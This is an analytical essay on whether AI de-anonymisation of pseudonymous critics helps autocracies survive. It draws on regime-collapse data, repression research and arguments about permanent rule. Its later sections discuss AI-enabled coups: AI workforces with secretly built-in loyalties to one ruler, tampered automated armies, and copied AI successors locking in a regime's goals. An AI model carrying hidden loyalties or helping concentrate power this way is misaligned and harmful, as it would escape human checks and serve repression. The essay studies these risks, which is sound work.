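Threats work only if obedience offers some protection, and it offers none if the police punish the silent as often as the outspoken. Whether false AI identifications create this problem depends on who is wrongly accused.

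Suppose a country has 300,000 pseudonymous critics and 30 million other adults, and the government accuses 100,000 people of being critics, 90,000 of them correctly. Each critic then has a 30% risk of being caught. If the 10,000 mistaken accusations fall randomly on everyone else, a silent person's risk of being accused is about 1 in 3,000. Because keeping quiet is still much safer than criticizing, the errors barely weaken the threat.

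But matching errors fall on people who resemble critics, such as a lawyer from the same city with the same hobbies, because the system picks the person who best fits the account. Suppose all 10,000 errors fall within a group of 50,000 such people.

| | Risk if silent | Risk if writing | Added risk from writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who doesn't resemble known critics | close to 0% | 30% | 30 points |
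| Someone who closely resembles known critics | 20% | 44% | 24 points |

The 44% combines the 20% risk of a wrong match with a 30% risk that the police correctly identify the person's own account. Even for these people, the threat is only a fifth weaker, so at 90% precision, false accusations would probably not destroy deterrence. They could still change how people feel about the government. If the police threaten a loyal lawyer over someone else's posts, he has a new grievance, and so do his family and colleagues. Xu cites research finding that indiscriminate repression provokes more resistance and deters fewer people than targeted repression.

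Wrongful arrests could also spread fear, because people seldom know whether an arrested neighbour really wrote the posts and may take the arrest as proof that the state can find anyone. That impression is hard to maintain if the real author keeps writing, as happened in Uganda when new posts appeared under the pseudonym Tom Voltaire Okwalinga while the man accused of using it was in custody.

The police have little incentive to correct mistakes if their superiors judge them by how many arrests they make. They are likely to take more care when a match points to a party member or a general's son, so the remaining errors would mostly affect people without connections.

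### What frightened people hide from their ruler

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. People who fear a ruler pretend to support him, so the more he frightens them, the less he knows what they think. He may then spend money on supporters who would desert him in a crisis.

Unmasking makes this problem worse if it silences critics. Pseudonymous complaints give a ruler fairly honest information for free, and he can use language models to summarise millions of them without identifying anyone. If he unmasks and punishes the people who wrote them, he loses much of what they would have told him later. Xu acknowledges that repression can have this effect, and suggests that rulers limit it by keeping most repression out of sight.

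Cheap surveillance could also replace the information the ruler has lost. People can fake support for the president in public, but it is harder to disguise for many years whom they call, where they go and what they read. According to Anthropic, the Malian platform flags people who use encryption or VPNs and tries to infer which of them are meeting in secret. If a ruler can learn people's views from their behaviour, he can frighten them and still know what they think.

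This is a serious objection to Wintrobe's argument, but such data are often ambiguous. Someone using a VPN may be reading banned news or watching football. People also change their behaviour once they learn what gives them away, for example by leaving their phones at home.

The information must also reach the ruler undistorted. A Chinese contractor who used Claude to write briefings for officials told it to put scare quotes around terms such as "human rights violations". Another group of users told it to write from "China's standpoint". Briefings written this way can mislead a ruler just as the Stasi's loyal officers did, and a language model can produce them faster.

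If a ruler can reliably catch the few people who organise protests, it may matter less that he cannot tell how many others would have followed them. That ignorance becomes dangerous to him when a protest starts without organisers he could have caught.

### Iran in January 2026

Such a protest began in Iran on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of the currency. Demonstrations spread across the country within days. On 8 January 2026 the authorities cut off the internet, and over that night and the next, security forces fired on crowds in many cities. The government later put the death toll at 3,117. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a monitoring group in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February, and some estimates are much higher.

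Security forces did not need to know the names of the people they shot. By the monitoring group's count, they killed about as many people as the Iranian unit in Anthropic's report claimed to have profiled in a year. The shutdown made it harder for protesters to share plans and videos, but it also left the state with fewer new posts to analyse. Identification probably mattered more afterwards, when the authorities arrested tens of thousands of people, although they could also use cameras, seized phones and informants to identify people.

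Iran's crackdown is compatible with Xu's theory, which covers stable autocracies that don't depend on oil or similar wealth. Xu accepts that a regime close to collapse may turn to mass violence. Iran exports oil and was in a severe economic crisis, so the findings from China are a poor guide to what its rulers would do.

Cheap unmasking could still have helped Iran's government earlier, by exposing people who used pseudonyms to call for strikes or protests. It would have done little about shopkeepers who knew one another from the bazaar and closed their shops openly. After the crowds formed, the government depended on armed men willing to shoot. In Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces did not attack, and the marches kept growing.

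## How autocracies end, and which endings depend on anonymous speech

Unlike Iran's security forces in January 2026, Romania's army stopped obeying orders in December 1989. The dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu had called a rally in Bucharest, and when the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him, he ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Soldiers arrested Ceauşescu within three days, and a firing squad shot him and his wife after a summary trial. Svolik points out in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that most dictators lose power to their own colleagues, although journalists usually portray dictators as falling the way Ceauşescu did.

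### Leaders and regimes

Svolik examined how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left by a regular procedure, such as an election.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

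He calls any removal by insiders a coup, even if no soldiers took part. On these figures, generals and ministers are a far greater threat to a dictator than bloggers are.

But the figures are for leaders, and regimes often outlive their leaders. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* therefore records the ends of regimes separately, for 280 autocracies that existed between 1946 and 2010. In their data, a regime ends when the group that supplies its leaders changes. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over, so the regime continued. When officers from one ethnic group overthrow a junta from another, the regime ends, even though soldiers still rule. By this definition, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime.

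More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median unbroken period of autocracy was 23 or 28 years, depending on how researchers define democracy.

### How often regimes end

Some types of autocracy end much more often than others. Geddes and colleagues found that about 13% of military regimes ended in a given year, compared with about 2% of monarchies.

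The average autocracy's risk of falling in a given year has dropped. Between 1946 and 2000, 198 regimes fell, or roughly 5% a year (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2020, *Digital Repression in Autocracies*). Between 2001 and 2017, excluding foreign invasions, 41 fell, or 3.8% a year, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere between about 2.7% and 5.2%. Part of the drop probably comes from the decline of military regimes, which made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% by the 2010s (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*).

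How regimes usually end has also changed. Coups ended about a third of the regimes that fell before 2001 but only 9% of those that fell later. The share that fell to protests rose from 16% to 23%, the same share as elections. These percentages also rest on few cases, since 23% is only about ten regimes.

A rough count extends these figures to 2024. Frantz and colleagues list about 50 regimes that were still in power at the end of 2017. Six had clearly ended by the end of 2024: those in Armenia, Malaysia, Sudan, Bangladesh, Botswana and Syria. A few other cases are arguable, such as Gabon, where officers removed the president in 2023 but a relative of his took over. Counting six to ten endings gives a rate of 1.7% to 2.9% a year. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because the list leaves out regimes founded after 2017, and young regimes tend to be fragile.

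The figures depend on which countries count as autocracies. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) uses a broader definition and counts 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. It found 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. Viktor Orbán lost an election in Hungary in April 2026. In Swissinfo's *How do autocracies and dictatorships come to an end?*, the political scientist Erica Frantz describes his government as an authoritarian regime that lost power at the polls.

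### Coups and splits among insiders

People who plan a coup usually discuss it with a few trusted colleagues rather than on public forums, so a program that reads pseudonymous posts would find nothing about their plans. Cheap unmasking might still help a ruler find disloyal officers who complain online under pseudonyms. It could also leave plotters with less evidence of whether the public would welcome them, though they can learn much of this from their own soldiers and relatives.

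Autocrats already use the internet to watch their subordinates. Frantz and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese censors often leave up Weibo posts about local corruption so that the central government can see how local officials behave. The central government could lose this information if unmasking silenced the people who write these posts.

Coups are also a smaller threat to long-serving rulers. Svolik argues that a dictator who survives long enough can gather so much power that his allies no longer dare to challenge him. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied leaders other than monarchs who had ruled for at least 20 years and were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Death removed 31% of them, revolts 24% and coups only 10%. The high share of coups in the overall count is therefore a poor guide to the rulers who seem most likely to stay for decades,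 and mass dissent is a greater threat to them than that count suggests.

Some regimes end because insiders change the rules or negotiate a way out. These insiders deal with one another in person. Public anger may prompt them to act, but they can see it in strikes, crowds and election results as well as in pseudonymous posts.

### Leaks by officials

An official can weaken a regime without joining a conspiracy, by leaking its secrets. In September 2000, Peruvian opposition politicians showed a leaked video of the intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, handing cash to a congressman. Two days later President Alberto Fujimori announced new elections, and in November he left for Japan. The leaker gave the recording to politicians and did not need a public account to release it.

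A language model can't identify someone from a video he passed on in private. An official who writes about confidential matters under a pseudonym is in much greater danger, because only people with access to the information could be the author. If 50 people saw a document, the security service has 50 candidates and probably years of their office emails. Lermen and colleagues found that recall rose as the pool of candidates shrank, down to 1,000 people, the smallest pool they tested.

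Before language models, governments could already investigate 50 suspects by checking who had opened a file or by questioning everyone. Cheap AI unmasking therefore probably makes a bigger difference for low-level insiders, such as a hospital clerk who describes how her employer hides deaths. Thousands of people might know what she knows, and no security service would have investigated them all.

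Some insiders reveal secrets under their own names. In March 2024 Péter Magyar published a recording in which his former wife, who had been Hungary's justice minister, described political interference in a corruption case. He went on to lead the main challenge to Orbán in 2026. Nobody seems to have counted how many regimes fell because of a leak, let alone a pseudonymous one. The share is probably small, since scandals usually topple leaders only when the elite is divided or the public is angry.

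### Elections

Opposition candidates have to campaign under their own names, and a secret ballot protects their voters without pseudonyms. Anonymous accounts can still help by spreading evidence of corruption before the vote or of fraud after it. They matter most where journalists can't safely report either. In Hungary, where criticising the government was legal, anonymous accounts were probably less important than rallies and a credible candidate.

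Autocracies that lose power in an election are the most likely to be followed by democracy. Geddes and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of regimes that ended through elections or insiders' rule changes gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those that ended by force. If unmasking mainly prevented peaceful endings, it could do more harm to democracy than its effect on the hazard rate suggests.

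### War and the ruler's death

Cheap unmasking would do little to save a regime from an invading army, as in Iraq in 2003, or from rebels like those who took Damascus in December 2024. Rebels can organise in territory where the police can't arrest them.

A ruler's death doesn't depend on anonymous speech either, and it seldom ends the regime. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* covers all 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. One year later, 87% of their regimes were still in place, compared with 43% when leaders left office in other ways.

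This comparison exaggerates how safe a ruler's death is for his regime, because the other ways leaders left office include coups and uprisings that also brought down the regime. A better baseline is the ordinary rate of regime failure. At 5% a year, 95% of regimes survive one year and 77% survive five. After a leader's death, 87% survived one year and 76% survived five. A leader's death therefore seems to make the first year more dangerous but to make little difference over five. However, these leaders had ruled for 16 years on average, so their regimes were probably sturdier than most.

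About 22% of regimes built around one man collapsed when he died, compared with 6% of regimes that had strong institutions, such as a party. Recent protests also raised the risk of collapse. By preventing protests, unmasking could make a succession safer for the regime, even if nobody was planning to use the ruler's death to overthrow it.

### How crowds turn insiders against the ruler

Of the ways autocracies end, uprisings depend most on pseudonymous speech, though many mass protests begin without it, as in Leipzig. Counting only the endings labelled "uprising" understates the influence of crowds, because a crowd can also persuade insiders to abandon the ruler.

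As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) explain in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, a dictator can lose power to a mass rebellion or to disloyal insiders. Insiders who face an uprising can back the ruler, join the crowd or remove him themselves. A general may go to prison if he shoots protesters and the ruler then falls, so he has to guess who will win. A large crowd makes the ruler look weaker, and each officer who defects makes the others less sure of the ruler.

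The political scientist Erica Chenoweth told Harvard's Belfer Center that shifts in loyalty among important groups are probably one of the main factors in whether mass campaigns succeed. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz likewise find that security forces usually decide the outcome, by refusing to protect the leader or removing him. They think Russia's elite would be unlikely to move against Vladimir Putin unless many citizens were already protesting.

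How a dataset records such cases depends on its definitions. In Sudan, protests that began in December 2018 grew into a huge sit-in outside the army's headquarters, and in April 2019 the generals arrested President Omar al-Bashir. Svolik classifies cases by who removed the leader, which makes this one a coup. A dataset that classifies them by why the leader fell would probably record an uprising. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz use "coup" only for removals without widespread protest, which excludes Bashir's.

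A crowd can also change who holds power without ending the regime. When protests over fuel prices spread across Kazakhstan in January 2022, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev used them to push aside his predecessor, Nursultan Nazarbayev, who still held much of the power. The ruling elite rushed to declare its loyalty to Tokayev.

Coups have also become more common again in parts of Africa. Gorokhovskaia, Grothe and Slipowitz, of the monitoring group Freedom House, count nine African countries that have had one since 2019. In Madagascar in 2025, an army unit sided with young protesters before taking power. Like several of the others, that coup removed an elected government, so it did not end an autocracy, but it shows that crowds still influence what soldiers do.

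### Why mass campaigns fail more often

Chenoweth has compiled records of mass campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence. Wilmot (2021) reports that the success rate dropped from 52% to 34% for nonviolent campaigns and to 8% for violent ones. In *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?*, Chenoweth (2022) describes the recent rate for nonviolent campaigns as the lowest in more than a century.

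Nonviolent campaigns have become more common, so a falling success rate need not mean fewer successes. Twenty campaigns with a 52% success rate would produce about ten victories, and so would 30 campaigns with a 34% rate. That may be why protests could account for a growing share of regime endings while each campaign became less likely to succeed.

Researchers disagree about why campaigns fail more often. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* attributes this mostly to changes in the movements themselves, including their smaller size. Peace Magazine reports that about 2% of the population joined the average campaign in the 1980s and that participation has since declined. In Swissinfo, Frantz suggests that social media may be responsible, since it helps people gather quickly without building the local organisations that keep a movement going.

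Governments may also have become better at defeating protest. Chenoweth describes restrictions on assembly and speech as among the methods that autocrats have standardised over about 15 years. Greater brutality seems a less likely cause. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports that governments carried out mass killings against 23% of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013, and that such killings had become rarer.

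If movements now depend too heavily on social media, cheap unmasking would hurt them at first but might push them back towards slower and sturdier ways of organising. If governments have become better at repression, unmasking would give them another tool that fits their existing methods. We can't tell from the success rates which explanation is right, because social media and the new methods of repression spread at about the same time.

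### Does digital repression keep regimes in power?

Frantz and colleagues tested this directly with data from 2001 to 2017. They built an index from expert ratings of how much each government censored, monitored and shut down social media, filtered and shut down the internet, and promoted platforms it controlled. They then compared each regime's score with whether the regime fell the following year, adjusting for its technical capacity, type and age, its citizens' online activity, and national income.

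Regimes that scored one point higher on digital repression, a little more than one standard deviation, had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. That is a third of the average risk. But the result was not statistically significant under two more common methods. When the researchers compared each regime with itself over time, more digital repression made almost no difference to the risk of collapse.

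Durable regimes may buy more technology. North Korea and Turkmenistan have the highest scores, and both regimes were firmly in control before there was much internet to censor. The Tunisian regime that fell to protests in 2011 has the third-highest score.

Comparing each regime with itself over time removes lasting differences between countries, but it can miss a real effect of repression. There were only 41 collapses, and a government may step up repression because it expects trouble. In that case, repression would tend to rise just before regimes fell and would look useless even if it helped. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) makes the related point that governments decide how much to spend on preventing dissent based on what they expect their opponents to do.

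The evidence on protest is stronger. In a given year, a regime had a 58% chance of facing at least one protest of 50 or more people. That chance fell by 4 to 6 percentage points when the regime's score rose by one point. Digital repression thus seems to prevent some protests, but most protests are too small to threaten a regime. The study also can't isolate the effect of unmasking, because the experts didn't rate that practice, and its data end before language models could unmask people.

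### A range for the hazard rate and the part due to mass dissent

Adding the rough count for 2018 to 2024 to the earlier data gives a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year since 2001. A reasonable range is 2% to 5%. The lower end fits the last few years, and the upper end fits the period before 2001.

The table estimates how much of this depends on mass dissent. It lists the routes by which regimes ended between 2001 and 2017, with the assumed number of endings on each route that required widespread public opposition. "Other routes" include rebellions, invasions and rule changes by insiders.

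| Route | Share of endings | Due to mass dissent, low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Election | 23% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Coup | 9% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Other routes | 45% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| All endings | 100% | 26% | 39% | 55% |

The percentages for elections are high because many of these elections took place during or after mass protests. Frantz and colleagues give Guinea in 2010 as an example but don't count how many such elections there were, so 40% is a judgement. The share of endings by protest is also uncertain because it comes from about ten cases. A range of 20% to 60% for the total is therefore safer than 26% to 55%.

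| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per year | 2% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Share due to mass dissent | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Hazard due to mass dissent | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3% |
| Hazard from everything else | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2% |

The only risks to a regime that cheap unmasking can directly reduce are mass dissent and, to a small extent, leaks and disloyal insiders. Even if it prevented every ending due to mass dissent, the best guess is that a regime's yearly chance of ending would fall from 3.5% to 2.1%, and the average regime would last about 48 years instead of 29. Such regimes would be severely entrenched, but still far from permanent. This calculation assumes that the other risks stay the same. They could rise if a ruler who no longer hears criticism makes more mistakes. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) finds that in more than two thirds of democratisations since 1800, rulers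 weakened their own hold on power by mistake while trying to keep it.

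## How a long-lived autocracy could become permanent

A regime that never faced another uprising could still fall to a coup, a lost war or a weak successor. The previous section's best guess is that these other causes end 2.1% of regimes a year. At that rate, a regime has about a 12% chance of surviving one century and a 1 in 40,000 chance of surviving five centuries. A permanent autocracy would have to bring all of these risks close to zero and keep them there. Several writers argue that AI could make this possible, though finding critics is a small part of most of their arguments.

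### Succession and the drift of values

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of the argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that demands complete obedience from the whole population. Caplan argues that these regimes used far more brutality than they needed to stay in power, because they also wanted to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

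He does need some, however, and his successors may be too squeamish for it. In a 2010 post for the economics site Econlib, Caplan blames the Soviet collapse on Mikhail Gorbachev's generation of leaders for not being ruthless enough. Caplan thinks Stalin would have murdered a few million people and kept power. Nobody can test that claim. But a gradual loss of ruthlessness from one generation of leaders to the next would explain how succession can endanger a regime even though few regimes fall soon after their ruler dies.

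Caplan thinks foreign rivals speed up the drift. In a 2005 post for Econlib, he argued that a totalitarian state competing with freer countries must expose its future leaders to them or fall behind, and that this exposure demoralises those leaders. He therefore worries most about technology that solves the succession problem and about a world government, which would leave no freer country to learn from.

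### What AI might do about each cause of collapse

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers addressing global problems, takes up Caplan's argument in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. It attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to foreign competition, internal resistance and failed succession, and suggests how AI might counter each. The table divides these causes more finely, and its last column is an assessment based on the evidence in earlier sections.

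| Cause of collapse | AI tool that might prevent it | What unmasking adds |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Surveillance, lie detection, autonomous weapons | Most: it exposes people who call for protests under pseudonyms |
| Splits in the elite | AI systems that replace officers and officials | Some: it exposes insiders who complain or leak under pseudonyms |
| Succession | Longer lives for rulers, or an AI system that carries out a dead ruler's wishes | Almost nothing |
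| Foreign rivals | Superior weapons, cyberattacks and strategy | Almost nothing |
| Drift in values | Personalised propaganda, AI systems with fixed goals | A little: future leaders read fewer critics |

Of the ideas in the table, an AI successor matters most for permanence. The most developed account is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, and that its makers can get it to pursue the goals they choose. Because software can be copied exactly, a regime could store many copies of a system that understands the ruler's goals, compare them regularly, and replace any copy that had changed. When a new situation arose, officials or other AI systems could ask an unaltered copy what the ruler would have wanted. The paper concludes that an institution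 built this way might pursue the same goals for millions of years if no outsider could overpower it.

Surveillance of citizens matters little in that argument. The institution lasts because its workers and soldiers are loyal machines, whatever the population thinks of it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how someone might get control of an AI workforce. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, who can refuse. An AI workforce could remove this check if it obeyed only the head of a government or company, if someone had secretly built loyalties into it, or if a small group had far better AI than everyone else.

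The same tools could make a ruler less secure. If an automated army obeys one person's commands, someone who steals the password or tampers with the software could take control of it without winning over any officers. Revolts might become hopeless while palace coups became easier. The country could then remain an autocracy forever even though no single regime lasted, which for most citizens would be little better than one permanent regime.

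Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) gives surveillance a larger role. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears four uses of AI by autocrats: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He imagines a government that uses powerful AI to break into the world's computers, read most communications, and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so openly. The unmasking that Lermen and colleagues tested is a modest part of this, because it only works if the critic has written something in public. A state with all the capabilities Amodei describes would hardly need unmasking.

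Amodei also disagrees with Caplan about foreign rivals. He argues that even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves. Caplan's mechanism gives some reason to doubt this, since the rivals would still tempt one another's future leaders, but it would fail if the future leader were software.

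### Would dissent still matter?

Unmasking reduces the risk of revolt, but a robot army would reduce it much more reliably. So whether unmasking helps make an autocracy permanent depends on whether its rulers still need their subjects' cooperation.

Rulers have needed ordinary people's cooperation for fighting and for work. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* hypothesises that industrialisation gave ordinary people unusual power because it gathered workers in cities, where they could strike, and because states came to depend on their taxes and sacrifices in war. *New 80k problem profile* (2025), Hadshar's summary of a longer study of power concentration, warns that automation could reverse this by making human labour less valuable. If factories could run without people, a general strike would no longer threaten the government.

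Force matters even more. In Leipzig and Bucharest in 1989, crowds won because armed men held back or changed sides. Amodei points out that autocrats have always depended on people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people will be. Machines could be built without such limits. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that states may soon be able to easily ignore mass protests, since their ability to produce weapons would no longer depend on their popularity.

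In the model of regime change from the section on collective action, a higher risk of punishment can save a regime that protest would otherwise have brought down. But if an automated army makes the regime strong enough to withstand a protest by the entire population, the regime survives whether or not the police can identify anyone.

This is a strong argument about the end point, and it implies that unmasking would add almost nothing to a fully automated autocracy. Sabotage is a possible exception. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* predicts that individual hackers and saboteurs will still be able to disrupt large systems, so a ruler would still want to find them. Unmasking pseudonymous speech may not help with this, because a careful saboteur doesn't need to publish anything.

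To become permanent, an autocracy would probably have to automate its army as well as its economy. The Shah of Iran drew much of his income from oil, which made him less dependent on taxpayers than most rulers, but he still fell in 1979. Oil workers had gone on strike, and in the final days the army declared itself neutral.

### The years before automation is complete

No ruler has a fully autonomous army yet. Amodei notes that the drones in Ukraine are not fully autonomous, and Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that semi-autonomous police robots are at an early stage. American police have robot dogs that can open doors, and about a dozen departments use a 400-pound, cone-shaped patrol robot. These machines can monitor a street but can't defend a capital against a determined crowd.

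Until better automated forces exist in large numbers, a ruler needs engineers to design them, officers to accept them and people to keep the economy productive enough to pay for them. Any of these people can still refuse. Suppressing dissent in this period could therefore decide which regimes survive long enough to stop depending on people. Even temporary unmasking could have a permanent effect if it saved a regime once, shortly before automated forces replaced the people it relied on.

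The period could also be unusually unstable. Amodei has predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If anything like that happens in an autocracy, many educated people will lose their incomes while humans still staff the police and army. Those who lose their incomes would have new reasons to protest, though they would have less power to strike.

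Unmasking might be especially useful against insiders at this stage. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company has built a secret loyalty to the president into military software, and she warns the public under a pseudonym. Identifying and arresting her might remove the best chance of stopping the project. But as with other leaks, if only a few people knew the secret, the security service could investigate them all without a language model.

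How much unmasking matters depends on how long the transition lasts. With an annual hazard rate of 3.5%, a regime has a 70% chance of surviving ten years and a 34% chance of surviving thirty. If mass dissent never brought down a regime, the chances would be 81% and 53%. The differences, 11 and 19 percentage points, are upper limits on what unmasking could add by preventing revolts, assuming they would otherwise bring down regimes at the usual rate. The true effect must be far smaller, since most revolts don't depend on pseudonyms. In a fast transition, unmasking has little time to make a difference, but opponents also have little time to adapt.

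Dissent matters before automation is complete (the transition argument) but may not matter afterwards (the opposing argument). Unmasking could therefore contribute to permanence mainly by helping a few more regimes survive until automation is complete. It can raise the chance of permanent rule by no more than it lowers the risk that these regimes fall before then, and the regimes it saves must still solve the other problems in the table by other means.

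### Starting from an elected government

The transition argument also applies to elected leaders. One who wants to stay in power indefinitely usually has to get past judges, an army loyal to the constitution, and another election. He can't imprison critics in large numbers until he has overcome at least some of these. But he controls the civil service from his first day, and officials can cancel a critic's contract or refuse her a job without asking a judge. Hugo Chávez's allies packed Venezuela's supreme court in 2004, the same year his government acquired its list of people who had signed the petition against him.

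With cheap unmasking, a government could build a similar list from pseudonymous posts, without the subpoenas that American courts and companies have sometimes resisted. It would probably most want to find officials who report abuses and organisers who are not yet well known. If these people fall silent early, the judges and voters who could still stop the government will learn less about what it is doing.

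Ball imagines how this might look in the United States. Federal agents arrive in a city that opposes the president, and residents begin to organise. The FBI has spent months running hundreds of AI-controlled accounts with believable histories, which have joined the residents' Signal and Telegram groups. Agents match the members to their real names and add their photos to facial recognition systems. When people take to the streets, the police are ready to arrest them for conspiracy or for obstructing officers. Encrypted groups would not protect organisers in this scenario, because the informants inside them are programs, and one agency could run thousands.

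Ball argues that the technology for all this already exists and that only policy and budgets prevent it. That is plausible for the surveillance but less so for the arrests. The government would still need officers to make them, prosecutors to bring charges and juries to convict, and mass arrests might anger voters. Even a leader who silenced every anonymous account could lose an election. Orbán lost one after his party had spent 16 years bending Hungary's institutions in its favour.

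Amodei worries that AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the officials who would normally object. He thinks recording every conversation in public places would probably be legal under the US Constitution, and AI could now use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and prevent any handful of people from commanding a drone army alone. But 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority could remove such rules when they became inconvenient.

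A country probably needs advanced AI to make its regime permanent. Amodei considers China the greatest danger and democracies that lead in AI the next greatest. He worries less about other autocracies, which may have large data centres but don't develop the best models. 80,000 Hours likewise suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the distant future by taking over one of the most powerful countries. Cheap unmasking adds little in China, where the police already have registration records. It adds much more in a weak autocracy such as Uganda, but Uganda can't build an automated army that could hold off the rest of the world. The United States has the technology, and unmasking would probably work well on its citizens. If unmasking makes a permanent autocracy more likely, much of the added risk may therefore come from a democracy that leads in AI becoming an autocracy.

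### Why permanence may be out of reach

Many people who take the danger seriously still think it unlikely. Caplan, quoted by Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the risk over roughly the next century below 1%, and its *Why Orwell would hate AI* puts it at much less than 1%. No regime has come close to permanent rule, which would require a dictator to gain power over much of the world or one of its strongest states, defeat everyone who resists, and anticipate every later social or technical change that could undo his work.

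Some sceptics doubt that AI helps autocrats much beyond the short run. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that any system for predicting dissent must trade false alarms against missed threats. Police who act on weak evidence punish loyal people and provoke a backlash, but if they wait for strong evidence, real opponents escape. The article says China swings between tightening and sudden loosening for this reason, and it urges democrats to expose the "panopticon bluff", the pretence that the state sees everything.

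This objection is a good reason to doubt that control would be perfect, but autocrats have never had perfect control, and better models can reduce both false accusations and missed opponents. As the section on repression found, even if a modest share of accusations were false, people would still be much safer staying silent than criticizing the government. Missed opponents are also less dangerous to a ruler whose army can't desert. The objection is strongest during the transition, when a backlash can still bring a government down.

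A deeper problem is that lock-in requires the regime's yearly risk of falling to keep shrinking, and over thousands of years something may happen that no one planned for. The AI itself could be the cause. If it misunderstood the ruler's wishes at the start, every exact copy would share the mistake, and comparing the copies would not reveal it. Finnveden and colleagues set much of this problem aside by assuming that AI will reliably pursue the goals it is given, which nobody in 2026 knows how to guarantee.

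The rates at which past autocracies ended may not hold in the future, because no past ruler could copy a loyal successor or command an army that never disobeys. But this common argument depends on machines that don't yet exist, and it doesn't show that the rates would fall to zero.

80,000 Hours gives a ruler who has the technology and tries to entrench himself only a 5% chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist him. Amodei doubts that resistance would work without AI as powerful as the ruler's, and fears that whoever leads in AI could use it to build still better AI and extend their lead. The estimate also accounts for resistance from the ruler's own citizens, and cheap unmasking would weaken some of that resistance before he had the technology.

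## An estimate of the added risk

There appears to be no published estimate of how much cheap unmasking would prolong autocratic rule, so the formula and arithmetic below are this reference's own. The first step estimates how far unmasking lowers the yearly chance that mass dissent ends a regime. The second converts that into the regime's chance of surviving 50 years. Most of the inputs are judgements based on limited evidence, and readers can replace any they disagree with and redo the sums.

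### How far the risk from mass dissent falls

r = q × d × e × (1 − v)

Here r is the proportional fall in the rate at which mass dissent ends regimes. If mass dissent ends 1.4% of regimes a year and r is 10%, the rate drops to 1.26%.

The share of critics who become newly identifiable, meaning that the state could not name them before and now has a chance of doing so, is q. It includes critics whom the software would miss, because they can't know this in advance and may go quiet anyway. In the invented comparison of two countries, q was 4.5% in the strong autocracy and 81% in the weak one. A range of 5% to 80% roughly covers both, and 30% is a reasonable guess for a regime in between.

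The fall in these people's participation is d. Its value is 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%, rounded from the earlier estimate that the number of active critics would drop by 18.5% (9% to 38%). That estimate is too high if people write less without quitting, but it also leaves out anyone the police arrest or warn, which makes it too low. Using it for d also assumes that people who stop posting become equally less likely to organise or join a protest.

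The third input, e, measures how strongly the success of mass dissent responds to participation. If e is 1, losing 10% of participants means 10% fewer regimes fall. Threshold models suggest a value above 1, because each person who stays at home may keep others at home. But movements can also compensate for lost numbers. *The Physics of Dissent and the Effects of Movement Momentum*, by Chenoweth and Belgioioso, defines momentum as the number of participants multiplied by the number of protest events in a week. By this measure, a movement that loses a tenth of its participants can keep its momentum by holding ten protests a week instead of nine. Using data on African countries between 1990 and 2014, the paper found that movements with modest support could compensate by concentrating their protests in time.

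Those results concern leaders who lost power irregularly, not regimes, and they don't give a value for e. A guess of 1.5, with a range of 0.5 to 3, allows for some knock-on effect. But it applies only to protests that depend on pseudonymous organisers or forums, estimated in the section on collective action at three in ten, with a range of one to six in ten. Multiplying the two gives an e of 0.45, with a range of 0.05 to 1.8.

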